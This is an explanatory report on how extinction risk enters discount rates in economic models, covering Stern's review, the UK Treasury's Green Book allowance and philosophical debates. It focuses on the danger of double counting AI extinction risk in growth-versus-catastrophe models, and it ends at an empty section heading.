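# Double counting of extinction risk in the discount rates of AI growth-versus-catastrophe models

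## How can a risk of extinction look like impatience?

Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. Governments do it when they assess whether a flood barrier will repay its cost, and economists do it when they add up the welfare of many generations. The usual reasons are impatience, the return that money could earn in the meantime, and the likelihood that later generations will be richer. Another reason is that humanity may die out before the benefit arrives. This possibility hardly matters for a flood barrier but matters a good deal for the distant future. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government discounted future welfare at 0.1% a year, almost entirely because of this possibility.

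Economists have since built models of advanced artificial intelligence that weigh faster growth against a chance that AI ends humanity. The best known, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), examines how much of that risk a society should accept. A journal version followed as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024). Such a model contains both an explicit probability of extinction and a discount rate. If the discount rate already allows for the same risk, the model counts it twice. The mistake is easy to make because a steady risk of extinction and plain impatience have the same mathematical form.

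### Discounting money and discounting welfare

*Discounting*, an introductory guide by Gollier (2024), gives the standard example: at a discount rate of 5%, a sure payment of 100 is worth 95.24 today if it is due next year and 0.76 if it is due in a century. Small changes in the rate have large effects over such long periods. At the end of 2023, the United States government cut its official rate for judging public policies from 7% to 2%, which raises the present value of 100 due in a century from about 0.12 to about 13.80 (own arithmetic).

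These are rates on money. Part of the reason for discounting money is that an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one, and people in the future will probably be rich. That is no reason to care less about their welfare. The Ramsey rule, after the economist Frank Ramsey, keeps the two matters apart:

discount rate on money = pure rate of time preference + γ × g

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ, the curvature, measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The pure rate of time preference is the yearly rate at which welfare itself gets less weight because it comes later.

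With Gollier's numbers, consumption grows at 2% a year, so it doubles in about 35 years. With γ = 2, doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter (one half, squared). That is a fall of about 4% a year, which matches the growth term of 2 × 2%. Adding the pure rate gives the discount rate on money, which is 4% if the pure rate is zero and 5% if it is 1%.

Gollier sets the pure rate to zero. He argues that impatience is reasonable in one person but becomes "collective racism towards future generations" when applied across generations. Whether or not he is right, an allowance for extinction would go in the pure rate, because the growth term concerns only how rich the survivors are. The pure rate is also the one that matters in the AI models. Jones calculates the utility people get from their consumption at each date and then discounts that utility, so he doesn't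 need a growth term in his discount rate. Using a 4% money rate there would count the wealth of future people twice, which is a separate mistake from counting extinction twice.

### From a yearly hazard to a discount rate

The extinction hazard is the probability per year that humanity ends, given that it has survived so far. If the hazard is a constant h, the probability that humanity survives t years is exp(−ht). A hazard of 1% a year gives a 37% chance of surviving a century and an expected future of 1/h, or 100 years.

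What should a planner do with that probability? For a single consumer who may die, Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, gave the answer that economists have mostly used since: weight the utility of each future date by the chance of being alive to enjoy it. The same step works for humanity as a whole. Let ρ stand for impatience, meaning a preference for the present alone, with no risk in it. The planner gives welfare at date t the weight exp(−ρt). Humanity exists at that date with probability exp(−ht), and if it does not, welfare is zero. Expected welfare at date t, as the planner counts it today, is therefore

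exp(−ht) × exp(−ρt) × u(t) = exp(−(ρ + h)t) × u(t)

Multiplying the discount factor e^(−ρt) by the survival probability e^(−ht) gives e^(−(ρ + h)t), so only the sum ρ + h affects the value of the future. If welfare is one unit a year for as long as humanity lasts, the whole future is worth 1/(ρ + h). That is 50 units for a planner with 2% impatience who sees no danger, for a perfectly patient planner who faces a 2% hazard, and for one with 1% of each. The three would also save and invest alike, as long as nothing they do affects the hazard, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from their saving alone.

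The sum also shows why assuming a risk of extinction appeals to economists who reject impatience. If ρ and h are both zero, the value of the future is infinite, and mathematical economists have long used this as an objection to treating all generations equally. Gollier replies that the Earth's life is finite because the Sun's is, so he relies on eventual extinction to keep the total finite.

*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a commentary on Jones's paper for readers outside economics, explains this in yearly steps. If humanity has a 99% chance of being alive next year, a unit of welfare next year is worth 0.99 units today in expectation, which is what a 1% discount would give. In yearly steps, the risk and the rate of impatience add only approximately. Johns Hopkins University's lecture notes *The Blanchard (1985) Model of Perpetual Youth* show this for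 an individual's risk of death. The exact weight is the survival probability divided by (1 + impatience), which is close to 1/(1 + impatience + risk). With 2% impatience and a 1% risk, the two figures are 0.9706 and 0.9709 (own arithmetic), a negligible difference. With a 20% yearly risk they are 0.784 and 0.820, which is a large enough difference to matter. In continuous time the rates add exactly, however large they are.

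### Where the likeness ends

All of this assumes that the hazard is constant, that nobody can change it, and that it enters the calculation only once. Any of these assumptions can fail, and at least one always fails in models of AI.

Impatience and extinction risk have different effects when a choice changes the hazard. A planner with 1% impatience and a 1% hazard and a planner with 2% impatience and no hazard both value the future at 50 units. If a programme halves the hazard, the first planner's discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5% and the value of the future rises to about 67 units (own arithmetic). The second planner gains nothing because there is no hazard to reduce. Adopting a dangerous technology raises the hazard, so a model of AI risk needs an explicit probability of extinction rather than a discount rate alone.

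A hazard may also vary over time. Suppose it is 1% a year for the next fifty years and 0.1% after that, because humanity gets through a dangerous period. The chance of surviving 150 years is then 55%, compared with 22% if the hazard had stayed at 1% (own arithmetic). A planner can still add the hazard to the rate of impatience in each year, but no single constant rate will reproduce the result. Uncertainty about the hazard has much the same effect. Someone who gives even odds to a hazard of zero and a hazard of 2% should put the chance of surviving a century at 57%, compared with 37% if the hazard were known to be 1%.

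In the extreme case, the danger comes all at once. If advanced AI carries a one-off chance p of killing everyone on the day it is adopted, every later year keeps the same fraction of its weight, 1 − p. A discount rate cannot reproduce this, because it reduces the weight of more distant years by more. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), whose main claim is that extinction risk weakens the incentive to prevent extinction, works through a related case in which everybody knows the date of extinction. Extinction then adds nothing to the discount rate, because welfare keeps its full weight until that date and there is none afterwards. The steady yearly discount comes from uncertainty about the date, with the same chance of extinction in each year that humanity survives to reach.

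Finally, a model may double count a source of extinction risk by including it once in the pure rate and again as an explicit hazard. A perfectly patient planner might borrow a 1% pure rate from an author who meant it wholly as an allowance for extinction, then add an explicit 1% hazard for the same causes. The combined rate is 2%, and the value of the future drops from 100 units to 50, although the planner is as patient as before and the world is no more dangerous. If the borrowed 1% covered asteroids and nuclear war and the explicit 1% covered AI, 2% would be the right total.

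### One person's death and everyone's

People also discount the future because they will die themselves, but only for a purely selfish person is extinction equivalent to this individual risk. *Debt, Deficits, and Finite Horizons* (Blanchard, 1985) models individual mortality as a constant chance of death at every age, an assumption nicknamed "perpetual youth". A consumer with a one-in-fifty chance of dying each year can expect to live fifty more years, whether they are twenty or ninety. This is absurd as a description of human ageing, but it makes mortality behave exactly like a constant discount rate.

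Growiec and Prettner add extinction to Blanchard's set-up and leave out every other reason for discounting. A person's yearly chance of dying is m, and humanity's yearly chance of extinction is M. A person must escape both risks to be alive after t years, so a selfish person gives that year the weight (1 − M)^t × (1 − m)^t. Such a person doesn't care which risk is larger, because either one would end their life.

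Now take a family line, or a planner who cares about everyone. Deaths shrink the population by the factor 1 − m each year, and births at rate b enlarge it by the factor 1 + b. The weight on year t becomes

(1 − M)^t × [(1 − m)(1 + b)]^t

If births exactly replace deaths, the square bracket equals one and individual mortality disappears, leaving (1 − M)^t. With a 1% death rate and a 0.1% extinction hazard, a selfish person gives a year of welfare a century away a weight of 0.33, while a planner with a constant population gives it 0.90 (own arithmetic). The planner's rate is lower because somebody else will be there to enjoy the year, not because the planner is more virtuous.

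For the planner, Growiec and Prettner find that this holds only in the long run. In the early years, the planner's weight does not follow a constant rate. They attribute this to extinction, which breaks the perpetual-youth assumption, but the extra term in their formula does not contain M. The term seems to arise because they count only people born from the starting date onwards, so the counted population starts small and grows. If the population were constant, a planner who also counted everyone already alive would have the simple rate from the first year.

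How much of individual mortality drops out of the discount rate depends on whose interests count. Growiec and Prettner also consider the "selfish gene" perspective, in which a birth only partly makes up for a death because a child carries only about half of a parent's genome. Individual mortality then stays partly in the discount rate even when the population is constant. The risk of extinction stays in full in every case they examine.

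Jones appears to contradict this. He remarks that his planner treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, and adds that many people feel the two should not count alike. The two results differ because they make different assumptions about births. Jones holds the birth rate per head fixed, so people who die are never replaced. The population stays 10% smaller at every later date, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare loses a tenth of the future, which equals the expected loss from a 10% chance of extinction. Growiec and Prettner's result is for a constant population, which requires births to rise whenever deaths do. Individual mortality drops out of the planner's discount rate only under that condition, which cannot hold after an extinction because nobody is left to have children.

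This also limits what a planner can learn from how people behave. Growiec and Prettner cite Matousek, Havranek and Irsova's meta-analysis of experiments, which puts the average person's discount rate at about 33% a year, while models of whole economies typically use about 5%. The gap may have other causes too, but individuals' discount rates may partly reflect their own risk of dying, which a planner for a constant population should leave out.

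### Notation

The same Greek letters mean different things in different papers. Stern and Gollier both use δ for the pure rate of time preference, which in Stern's case is mostly extinction risk. Jones uses δ for the probability that AI kills everyone, which is annual in his simple model and one-time in his richer one. He uses ρ for the rate at which utility is discounted, whatever the reason. A reader who put Stern's δ of 0.1% into Jones's equations would mistake a discount rate for the probability that AI kills everyone.

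| Symbol | Meaning | Nearest symbol in Jones |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Impatience: preference for the present alone, with no risk in it | Part or all of ρ |
| h | Other hazard: yearly chance of extinction from all causes except AI | None; a reader may take it to be inside ρ |
| a | Lasting AI hazard: yearly chance of extinction for as long as advanced AI is in use | δ in the simple model |
| p | One-off AI risk: a single chance of extinction at the moment of adoption | δ in the richer model |
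| R | Effective discount rate: impatience plus hazards, adjusted for births and deaths | ρ − b + m |

The term a matches Jones's simple model only loosely, because that model starts with a yearly risk and then, to keep the algebra short, applies all of it at once. In full, R = ρ + h + a − b + m, which reduces to ρ + h + a when births and deaths balance. If the planner adopts AI and welfare then stays at u a year for as long as humanity lasts, the future is worth (1 − p) × u/R.

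## What extinction risk did Stern and the British Treasury put into the discount rate?

Nicholas Stern was head of the British government's economic service when he led the 2006 review of climate change. The Treasury's Green Book, the government's manual for appraising public projects, already included an allowance for catastrophe in its discount rate. Stern allowed 0.1% a year for the chance that humanity dies out, while the Green Book allowed 1% a year for catastrophes in general. Because the two figures cover different risks, anyone who borrows one for a model of AI needs to know what it covers.

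### Stern's 0.1%

Stern begins from the ethical claim that a person's welfare should count equally whenever that person is born. He discusses it in chapter 2 of the review and its technical annex, following economists back to Frank Ramsey, who in 1928 called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". People are impatient with their own money, but Stern replies that their saving partly reflects the chance that they will die before they can spend it, and that this has little bearing on what one generation owes to another a century later.

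Stern gives future welfare less weight only because the people concerned may never exist. He assumes a constant yearly extinction hazard, δ, and uses the resulting chance of survival, exp(−δt), as his discount factor. His pure rate of time preference is therefore the extinction hazard alone, with no allowance for impatience.

The annex tabulates survival probabilities, which lets readers judge whether a given pure rate is a believable extinction risk. The figures below use the same formula and include the Green Book's rates for comparison.

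| Yearly rate, read as an extinction hazard | Chance of surviving 10 years | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of extinction within 100 years | Who uses the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 9.5% | Stern |
| 0.5% | 95.1% | 60.7% | 39.3% | Green Book, for impatience |
| 1.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 63.2% | Green Book, for catastrophe |
| 1.5% | 86.1% | 22.3% | 77.7% | Green Book, for both together |

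Stern thought that even 0.1% a year looked high. It implies an almost one in ten chance of extinction per century, and he noted that humanity's survival until now would be remarkable if it had always faced that risk. He used the figure anyway and saw only a weak case for a higher one. A rate of 1.5% would mean a 14% chance of extinction within ten years, which he considered implausible.

The 0.1% is Stern's judgement about what is tolerable, not a sum of separate estimates for each danger. His main illustration is a devastating meteorite. He also considers partial extinction, in which a large fraction of the population dies, for example from nuclear war or an outbreak of disease. He does not mention AI, but he refers to man-made forces in general, so his wording doesn't exclude it. Because he gives no cause a share of the total, nobody can subtract an AI component from it. The possible overlap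 is small, however. Even if AI accounted for the whole figure, a model that used Stern's rate and added an explicit AI hazard would count at most 0.1% a year twice.

In the annex, Stern describes the causes of partial extinction as having little to do with climate change. He deals with climate catastrophe separately, in the simulations behind his cost estimates. Those simulations include a growing chance of an abrupt loss of 5% to 20% of output once warming passes an uncertain threshold, which averages about 5°C. Such a loss would make people poorer but would not end humanity, so Stern did not count climate catastrophe twice. However, he may have left out a benefit of climate policy. His extinction hazard stays the same whatever happens to emissions, so his estimates would not count the benefit of a policy that made human extinction less likely.

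Stern also notes that individual projects can fail for reasons unrelated to human survival. An allowance for those failures could reasonably be higher than any he would accept for extinction, and he refers readers to the Green Book for that case.

### The Treasury's 1%

The Green Book's rate is a rate on money, so it includes the growth term of the Ramsey rule. In its current guidance, HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), the formula is

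discount rate = δ + L + μg = 0.5% + 1.0% + (1.0 × 2.0%) = 3.5%

The Treasury's μ is the curvature, g is the growth of consumption per head, and L is the catastrophe allowance. Its δ stands for impatience alone, whereas Stern's δ stands for extinction alone. Freeman, Groom and Spackman (2018), in *Social Discount Rates for Cost Benefit Analysis*, describe adding L as Treasury practice and say that it covers "certain types of risk".

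HM Treasury defines L as "an allowance for unpredictable risks that are not normally included in appraisal", such as disruption from a natural disaster unconnected with the project. L also includes a small premium for systematic risk. Most public projects bring their largest benefits when the country is already doing well and extra money is worth less, so they are worth slightly less than projects whose benefits have the same average value but don't depend on the state of the economy.

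If the Treasury's 1% a year were an extinction hazard, humanity would have a 63% chance of dying out within a century. The Treasury's guidance shows that the 1% cannot mean this. In it, the Treasury warns officials that the standard rate may not suit overseas aid, partly because the probability of catastrophic risk differs between countries. The probability of human extinction is the same in every country. The Treasury also lowers its rate for distant years because the parameters are uncertain, and in one version the whole rate, including the growth term, falls to 0.86% after 300 years. A known and permanent extinction hazard of 1% would keep the rate at 1% or above unless consumption were shrinking.

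The Treasury's 2003 Green Book, which introduced the 3.5% rate, described L as covering events that would wipe out a project's returns or radically alter them. Its examples included obsolescence through new technology, natural disasters and major wars. A flood barrier stops producing benefits if the town behind it empties, and a railway may lose its passengers to a better form of transport. A 1% yearly chance of such an event is quite believable for a single project. An AI system that made a railway pointless would fit the Treasury's description well. One that killed everybody would also fit, since the railway's returns would be gone, but the Treasury's examples are more ordinary than extinction.

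The Treasury now cites published research for impatience, curvature and growth but gives no source for the 1%. Part of it seems to come from the risk of individual death. *Social time preference rate for use in long term discounting*, a 2002 report for the government by the consultancy Oxera, discussed L under the heading "Changing life chances". By then, several British economists had estimated a term like this from the average person's yearly risk of dying, which is about 1% in Britain. If the 1% does come from mortality tables, it has little to do with extinction, and a planner for a constant population should leave it out.

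The most recent official review, Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), comes close to saying this. The Treasury commissioned it to examine the whole rate, including whether L still served its purpose. In the technical annexes, Freeman and Groom conclude that individual mortality should not influence L and that L's current value overstates the risk of "absolute societal collapse". They would account for obsolescence by lowering a project's forecast benefits. L would then adjust only for systematic risk, and would still be 1% for an average project. A modeller who found 1% in both the old and new formulas could easily assume that it still included an allowance for catastrophe, although the new 1% would cover only systematic risk.

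Freeman and Groom also bring in a separate allowance for rare disasters, and they subtract it:

risk-free rate = 0.5% + (1.25 × 1.5%) − 0.5% = 1.875%

They round this to 2% after comparing it with government bond yields, a survey and other countries' practice, and the 1% for systematic risk brings the total to 3%. The catastrophe term has a minus sign here, although Stern's allowance for catastrophe raises his rate, because the disasters that Freeman and Groom have in mind leave people alive but much poorer. Savings would be especially valuable to those people, so the prospect of such a disaster is a reason to save more now. After an extinction nobody is left to use the savings, so that prospect is a reason to save less. In its terms of reference for the review, the UK government treated L in the second way and said that a high value means society should consume more in the near term. A single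 "catastrophe" term that covers both kinds of event mixes a reason for a higher rate with a reason for a lower one.

The Treasury has since announced that it will cut the rate from 3.5% to 3%. According to the American radio station WDEZ, the government will publish the details and its response to the review with the budget on 28 October 2026. The new rate matches the total that Freeman and Groom recommended, but it could still include a catastrophe term.

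The Green Book adopts Stern's ethical argument only in part. For projects that last more than fifty years, the Treasury asks officials to repeat the calculation without impatience, and it cites Stern as the reason. This test removes the 0.5% for impatience but keeps L at 1% instead of adopting Stern's lower estimate of extinction risk. The resulting rate is 3%, at which a benefit thirty years away keeps 41% of its value. With Stern's 0.1% in place of L, the rate would be 2.1% and the benefit would keep 54% (own arithmetic). Earlier UK government guidance on transfers between generations also applied Stern's objection only to the 0.5%.

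The test may not last, because Freeman and Groom recommend dropping it in favour of a single rate for each level of risk and length of project. Under their proposal, officials would instead show the undiscounted benefits year by year and discuss fairness between generations separately. CETEx's *How should the UK government be changing its approach to discounting*, a submission from a research centre at the London School of Economics, supports Stern's position and recommends that the Treasury set the rate of impatience to zero throughout, on the grounds that any positive rate favours people alive now in a way that is hard to justify morally.

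### Disputes over Stern's rate

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng agrees with Stern that only doubt about whether future people will exist can justify discounting their welfare, but he considers 0.1% far too high. A lower rate would hardly matter for most public projects, but it greatly raises the value of preventing extinction. Humanity can expect to survive another 1,000 years if the extinction risk is 0.1% a year, and 10,000 years if it is 0.01%, so preventing extinction today would be worth ten times as much at the lower risk (own arithmetic, assuming constant welfare and no impatience).

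Humanity's long survival is good evidence that the extinction risk from natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes is well below 0.1% a year. It is much weaker evidence about nuclear weapons, which have existed only since 1945, and no evidence about technologies that nobody has built yet. A rate of 0.1% could therefore be too high as a permanent rate but reasonable for this century.

Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist and one of the review's best-known critics, accepted the 0.1%. In his 2006 comments he objected to the other ethical number in the Ramsey rule, Stern's curvature of 1. He tested the pair of numbers by asking how much a society that believed in them would save. In a simple economy where output depends only on capital and investment earns a return r, the best share of income to save is

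saving rate = (r − pure rate) / (γ × r)

With a 4% return, a pure rate of 0.1% and γ = 1, the saving rate is 97.5% of income. No society could live on the remaining 2.5%, and Dasgupta concluded that γ should be higher. Setting γ to 3 reduces the saving rate to 32.5%. Raising the pure rate to 1% and leaving γ at 1 still gives 75% (own arithmetic), so a higher pure rate does little to solve the problem.

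Kenneth Arrow had earlier suggested a pure rate of about 1%, largely because lower rates implied implausibly high saving. Stern discusses this in his annex and calls the remedy ad hoc, since other features of the model also affect how much people should save. Arrow's 1% therefore has a different origin from Stern's 0.1%, which represents extinction risk. An AI model that used Arrow's rate and then added an extinction hazard would not obviously count that risk twice.

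William Nordhaus, who built one of the first economic models of climate change, rejects Stern's method altogether. In his 2007 review of Stern, he argues that the discount rate should match the returns people actually get on their investments. Stern's assumptions give a discount rate on money of about 1.4% (a pure rate of 0.1% plus growth of 1.3%). If the true return were 4%, the pure rate would have to be 2.7% under Stern's growth rate and curvature. Treated as an extinction hazard, that would mean a 93% chance of extinction within a century (own arithmetic), but Nordhaus makes no such claim. His pure rate is the part of the market return that growth and curvature don't explain. It might include impatience, fear of death, some allowance for disaster or an error in γ, and a modeller who borrows it cannot look up how much of it is extinction risk.

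Nordhaus illustrates the effect of the pure rate with an imaginary flaw in the climate that would keep consumption 0.1% lower from 2200 onwards, for ever. He calculates that, on Stern's assumptions, the world should be willing to give up 56% of a year's consumption today to remove it. The figure is so high because a pure rate of 0.1% reduces the weight of welfare two centuries from now by less than a fifth, and the small losses after that add up over a very long time. At a pure rate of 2.7%, removing the flaw would be worth about 0.02% of a year's consumption (own arithmetic). Nordhaus takes the 56% as a sign that Stern's rate is unreasonable. A defender of Stern could answer that the example depends on damage that continues for ever, which few real projects involve.

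Stern responds to the appeal to markets by arguing that they do not contain the information Nordhaus wants. Investors reveal how they trade off their own consumption over a few decades, but people born in 2200 cannot take part in today's markets. In a later paper on ethics and climate policy, Stern complains that many discussions of discounting overlook such problems with market information. The complaint seems fair when the question is what the living owe to the unborn. It has less force when a government has to choose between emission cuts and another investment that would also benefit future people, because the return on that other investment matters whatever one's ethical views.

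Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, agree with Stern that the pure rate is an ethical matter but find his treatment of it "unbalanced" because he ignores "agent-relative ethics". On this view, which they trace to David Hume, what people ought to do depends partly on their relationship to those affected. Parents may put their own children ahead of strangers, and a generation may put itself and its children ahead of people who will live in 500 years. That would justify a positive discount rate on welfare even if humanity were certain to survive. They add that most people around the world probably think this way.

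Stern was not persuaded, and in the same later paper he finds that the philosophical principles he examines give "little support" to discrimination by date of birth. Dietz, Hope and colleagues (2007), members of the team behind the review, had already told other critics that reasonable people differ about ethics but that this "does not mean any old assumption will do". Popularity alone would not meet that standard. Agent-relative ethics has a respectable argument for it, but it does not lead easily to a constant rate. A constant rate reduces the weight given to each generation by the same proportion relative to the one before. People may care more about their grandchildren than about their descendants ten generations later, but few would feel any difference between the tenth generation and the eleventh.

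Even if Beckerman and Hepburn are right, their argument doesn't change Stern's 0.1% allowance for extinction. Partiality towards one's own generation, like impatience, is a reason to discount that doesn't depend on risk, so it would be added to that allowance.

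## Is discounting for extinction a time preference at all?

Stern sets the pure rate of time preference equal to the probability of extinction, with no allowance for impatience, and several philosophers have asked whether that probability belongs in a rate of time preference.

### Parfit's objection

Uncertain benefits deserve less weight than certain ones. In *An attack on the social discount rate*, the philosopher Derek Parfit calls a reduction of this kind a "Probabilistic Discount Rate". He asks whether predictions about the distant future are less likely to be correct, and whether a correctly predicted event matters less because it happens later. Such predictions are often less likely to be correct, but that is no reason to think that the events that do happen matter less because they happen later.

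In a 1984 book, Parfit applied this to deaths from nuclear radiation. At a rate of 5% a year, one death next year outweighs about 285 million deaths in 400 years (this report's calculation; Parfit says more than a billion), which he considers outrageous. People may reasonably worry less about radiation that escapes in 400 years if they expect doctors to have found a cure by then, but their reason is that the deaths probably won't happen, not that the deaths would matter less.

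Parfit objected to using time as a stand-in for probability because it misdescribes what people believe, making an improbable harm look like an unimportant one. He also argued that it gives wrong answers, because probabilities don't fall by a fixed percentage each year and some rise. A buried container of nuclear waste, for example, is more likely to have leaked after 1,000 years than after ten. Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen argued for the same position in 1992.

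The objection that discounting for extinction gives wrong answers does not apply to Stern's allowance as long as the extinction hazard is constant, but the objection that it misdescribes the reason for discounting still does. A reader who finds a pure rate of 1% in a table of parameters cannot tell whether it represents impatience, the risk from asteroids or the risk from AI. Parfit wanted economists to state each reason for discounting separately, and a modeller who did so would probably notice having counted the same risk twice.

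### Events that make a policy irrelevant

The philosopher Kian Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, agrees that a life is worth the same whenever it occurs, but he defends a positive discount rate on welfare, based on the probability that a policy will make no difference. An event counts towards the rate if its probability is independent of everything in the model and the future afterwards is equally good whichever policy the planner chose. A plague unrelated to the climate would not count, because the number of victims depends on population size, which climate policy can affect.

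Suppose a planner compares two climate policies worth 100 and 80 units to people in 2100, and there is a 10% chance that an asteroid kills everyone first. If the asteroid hits, both policies lead to the same outcome, so that case doesn't affect the comparison. The policies differ by 20 units with a 90% probability, which is an expected difference of 18 units (own arithmetic). Multiplying both values by 0.9 gives the same answer, and the planner never has to decide how bad extinction is. John Broome, another philosopher, would rather list every scenario with its probability and value. Mintz-Woo accepts that this is ideal in principle but considers his own method more practical because extinction is hard to value.

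Broome also complains that discounting makes the importance of an event depend on when somebody judges it. Someone in Caesar's time who discounted at 0.1% a year would have given a death in the Second World War about a seventh of the weight of a death in Caesar's own wars (own arithmetic). Mintz-Woo replies that people in Caesar's time could only guess at the future, whereas people today know what happened. His reply suggests a way to tell extinction discounting from impatience. If it became certain that humanity would survive until 2200, a planner who discounted only for extinction would stop discounting the years before 2200, but an impatient planner would not. Mintz-Woo finds the name "pure rate of time preference" misleading, partly because he doubts that a society can have preferences.

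Extinction is only one of the events that meet his conditions. For climate policy he adds the chances that humanity leaves Earth, or stays but lives sheltered from the climate, for example under domes. He puts each at 1% by 2100, or about 0.01% a year. With Stern's 0.1% for extinction, the total is 0.12% a year. He offers his figures as a rough illustration. He also equates an even chance of extinction by 2100 with a rate of 0.42% a year, which looks like a slip, because a constant hazard would have to be about 0.86% (own arithmetic). He mentions AI only as something that might let people upload their minds and so escape the climate, which he considers very unlikely.

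Because Mintz-Woo's definition is wide, the right rate depends on the policy under study. Earth's climate would not matter to people on Mars, but AI could still enrich or kill them. An economic model of AI that uses the 0.12% rate should therefore exclude the parts that account for people leaving Earth or living in domes.

Whether the risk of extinction from AI belongs in the discount rate depends on the decision being modelled. If a government is choosing between two climate policies, the probability that an AI built elsewhere kills everyone belongs in the rate, because the choice of policy doesn't affect it. A planner deciding whether to adopt AI must leave that risk out of the rate, because its probability depends on the decision. Mintz-Woo warns that the model must not already contain the events that the rate accounts for, "or else there could be double-counting". He thought that existing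 climate models avoided this mistake.

### How few dangers behave like a steady rate

In a 2017 work on discounting in climate policy, the philosopher Christian Tarsney has little objection to treating a risk as a discount rate if it is roughly constant and no policy can change it. He thinks very few risks qualify. Even asteroid impacts, the usual example, don't qualify, because a richer, more technologically advanced society would be better at deflecting asteroids. Nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts do qualify, but they are so improbable that they justify only a rate close to zero.

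Mintz-Woo is less strict and requires only that an event be independent of the model, though he admits that nothing real meets his conditions exactly. Treating asteroid risk as independent does little harm when a climate policy barely affects asteroid defence. It could do more harm in a model of AI, because faster technological progress could also reduce asteroid risk, and a fixed discount rate would miss that gain.

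More broadly, Tarsney objects that a rate stops being a useful simplification once it needs constant adjustment to fit the facts. He imagines two people, living 50 and 100 years from now, who are both half as rich as today's donor. With a curvature of 1, a unit of consumption is worth twice as much to either of them as to the donor. The equivalent yearly discount rate is −1.4% for the person 50 years away and −0.7% for the person 100 years away. Similarly, a 10% chance of extinction today, with no danger afterwards, is equivalent to a rate of 1.05% a year for people ten years away and 0.105% a year for people a century away (own arithmetic).

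Tarsney also accuses the philosopher Joseph Heath, who defends discounting, of double counting. Heath argued that public institutions may reasonably put nearer generations first, partly because the effects of policies on distant ones are harder to foresee. Tarsney replies that economic analyses of climate policy already include this uncertainty in their estimates of what each policy will achieve, so adding it to the discount rate would count it twice.

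### Deriving the rate from equal treatment

Some economists believe that discounting is mathematically unavoidable. Tjalling Koopmans showed in 1960 that no well-behaved ranking of all possible futures can give every generation equal weight if generations follow one another forever. *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) avoids this result by assuming that humanity will eventually die out.

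The three economists imagine an impartial planner who might turn out to be anyone in society and who assigns an equal chance to being each person. The chances can't be equal across an endless series of possible people, because infinitely many equal chances cannot add up to one. They therefore make the chances equal on the condition that a person's generation comes into existence.

Suppose each generation consists of one person, and humanity has an even chance of surviving from one generation to the next. The expected number of people is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. The planner has a 1/2 chance of being the first person, a 1/4 chance of being the second and a 1/8 chance of being the third. Dividing each chance by the probability that the person exists gives 1/2 every time (own arithmetic), so the planner does not favour anyone for being born early.

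The result needs two main assumptions. The expected number of people who will ever live must be finite, and each person's utility must have both a floor and a ceiling. The journal version of 2020 also sets the utility of never existing at zero. The planner should then maximise the sum, over all generations, of

(probability that the generation exists) × (total utility of its members)

Later generations get less weight only because they are less likely to exist, and the derivation does not assume impatience. Its assumptions do exclude some cases, such as a hazard of 0.1% a year with a population that grows by 0.2% a year forever, because the expected number of people would then be infinite. Logarithmic utility is unbounded above and below, so it meets the assumptions only if consumption stays between a positive minimum and a finite maximum.

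In the 2018 version, Chichilnisky and colleagues describe extinction as "perhaps partly subject to human influence". In the 2020 version, they treat it as beyond human control and give natural examples: the ageing of the sun, asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts. A discount rate based only on those dangers would not include AI risk. It would also be lower than Stern's 0.1% if natural risks are as low as humanity's long survival suggests.

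### A planner who dislikes catastrophes

In all these accounts, a patient planner discounts for extinction at exactly the extinction hazard. Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, show that this holds only if the planner adds up expected utilities. Their planner may also care about how many generations are lost together. A planner with a taste for "catastrophe avoidance" prefers a 10% chance of losing one generation to a 5% chance of losing two, although the expected loss is the same. Such a planner doesn't favour early generations, because swapping the fortunes of two generations makes no difference to the planner when outcomes are certain.

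If successive generations enjoy utilities u₁, u₂ and so on, Bommier and Zuber value the whole history at

U = (1/ε) × [1 − (1 − εu₁)(1 − εu₂)…]

Here ε measures how much the planner dislikes catastrophes, and as it approaches zero, U becomes the ordinary sum of utilities. If ε = 0.5 and each generation has a utility of 1, one generation is worth 1 and two are worth 1.5 instead of 2. The planner therefore prefers one generation for certain, worth 1, to an even chance of two or none, worth 0.75, while a planner who adds up utilities is indifferent.

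Now suppose that the first generation certainly exists and the second has a 10% chance of never existing. The planner can give a little extra welfare to one of them. A unit given to the first generation counts in full if the second never exists and half if it does, because the planner cares less about each generation's welfare when the other is also doing well. Its expected value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A unit given to the second generation has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The planner therefore discounts the second generation's welfare by 18% (1 − 0.45/0.55), compared with 10% for a planner who adds up utilities (own arithmetic).

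With only two generations, the effect fades as extinction becomes less likely. At a 1% hazard, the planner discounts the second generation by just 2%. It does not fade when the future is open-ended. Bommier and Zuber's discount rate per generation is then

h + (1 − h) × εu

where h is the extinction hazard per generation. With the same ε and a 1% hazard, the rate is 50.5%, and it approaches 50% as the hazard approaches zero. If a generation lasts thirty years, 50.5% is equivalent to about 2.3% a year, while the hazard itself is only 0.03% a year (own arithmetic).

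Bommier and Zuber explain that the less likely extinction is, the longer humanity can expect to last and the more it loses when extinction comes. The formula for U suggests another explanation. With these numbers, no history can be worth more than 2, and a history of ten generations is already worth 1.998. Extra welfare therefore adds much value only in histories that end early, and later generations never exist in those histories.

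This ceiling is also a reason to doubt the criterion. A planner who is meant to be averse to catastrophes would hardly mind if humanity died out after ten generations. Bommier and Zuber also consider a planner who would rather have everyone share the same fate, and they don't favor either preference. For this second planner, ε is negative and the discount rate is lower than the hazard, but the expected value may be infinite when the hazard is very small.

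### Adding an AI hazard

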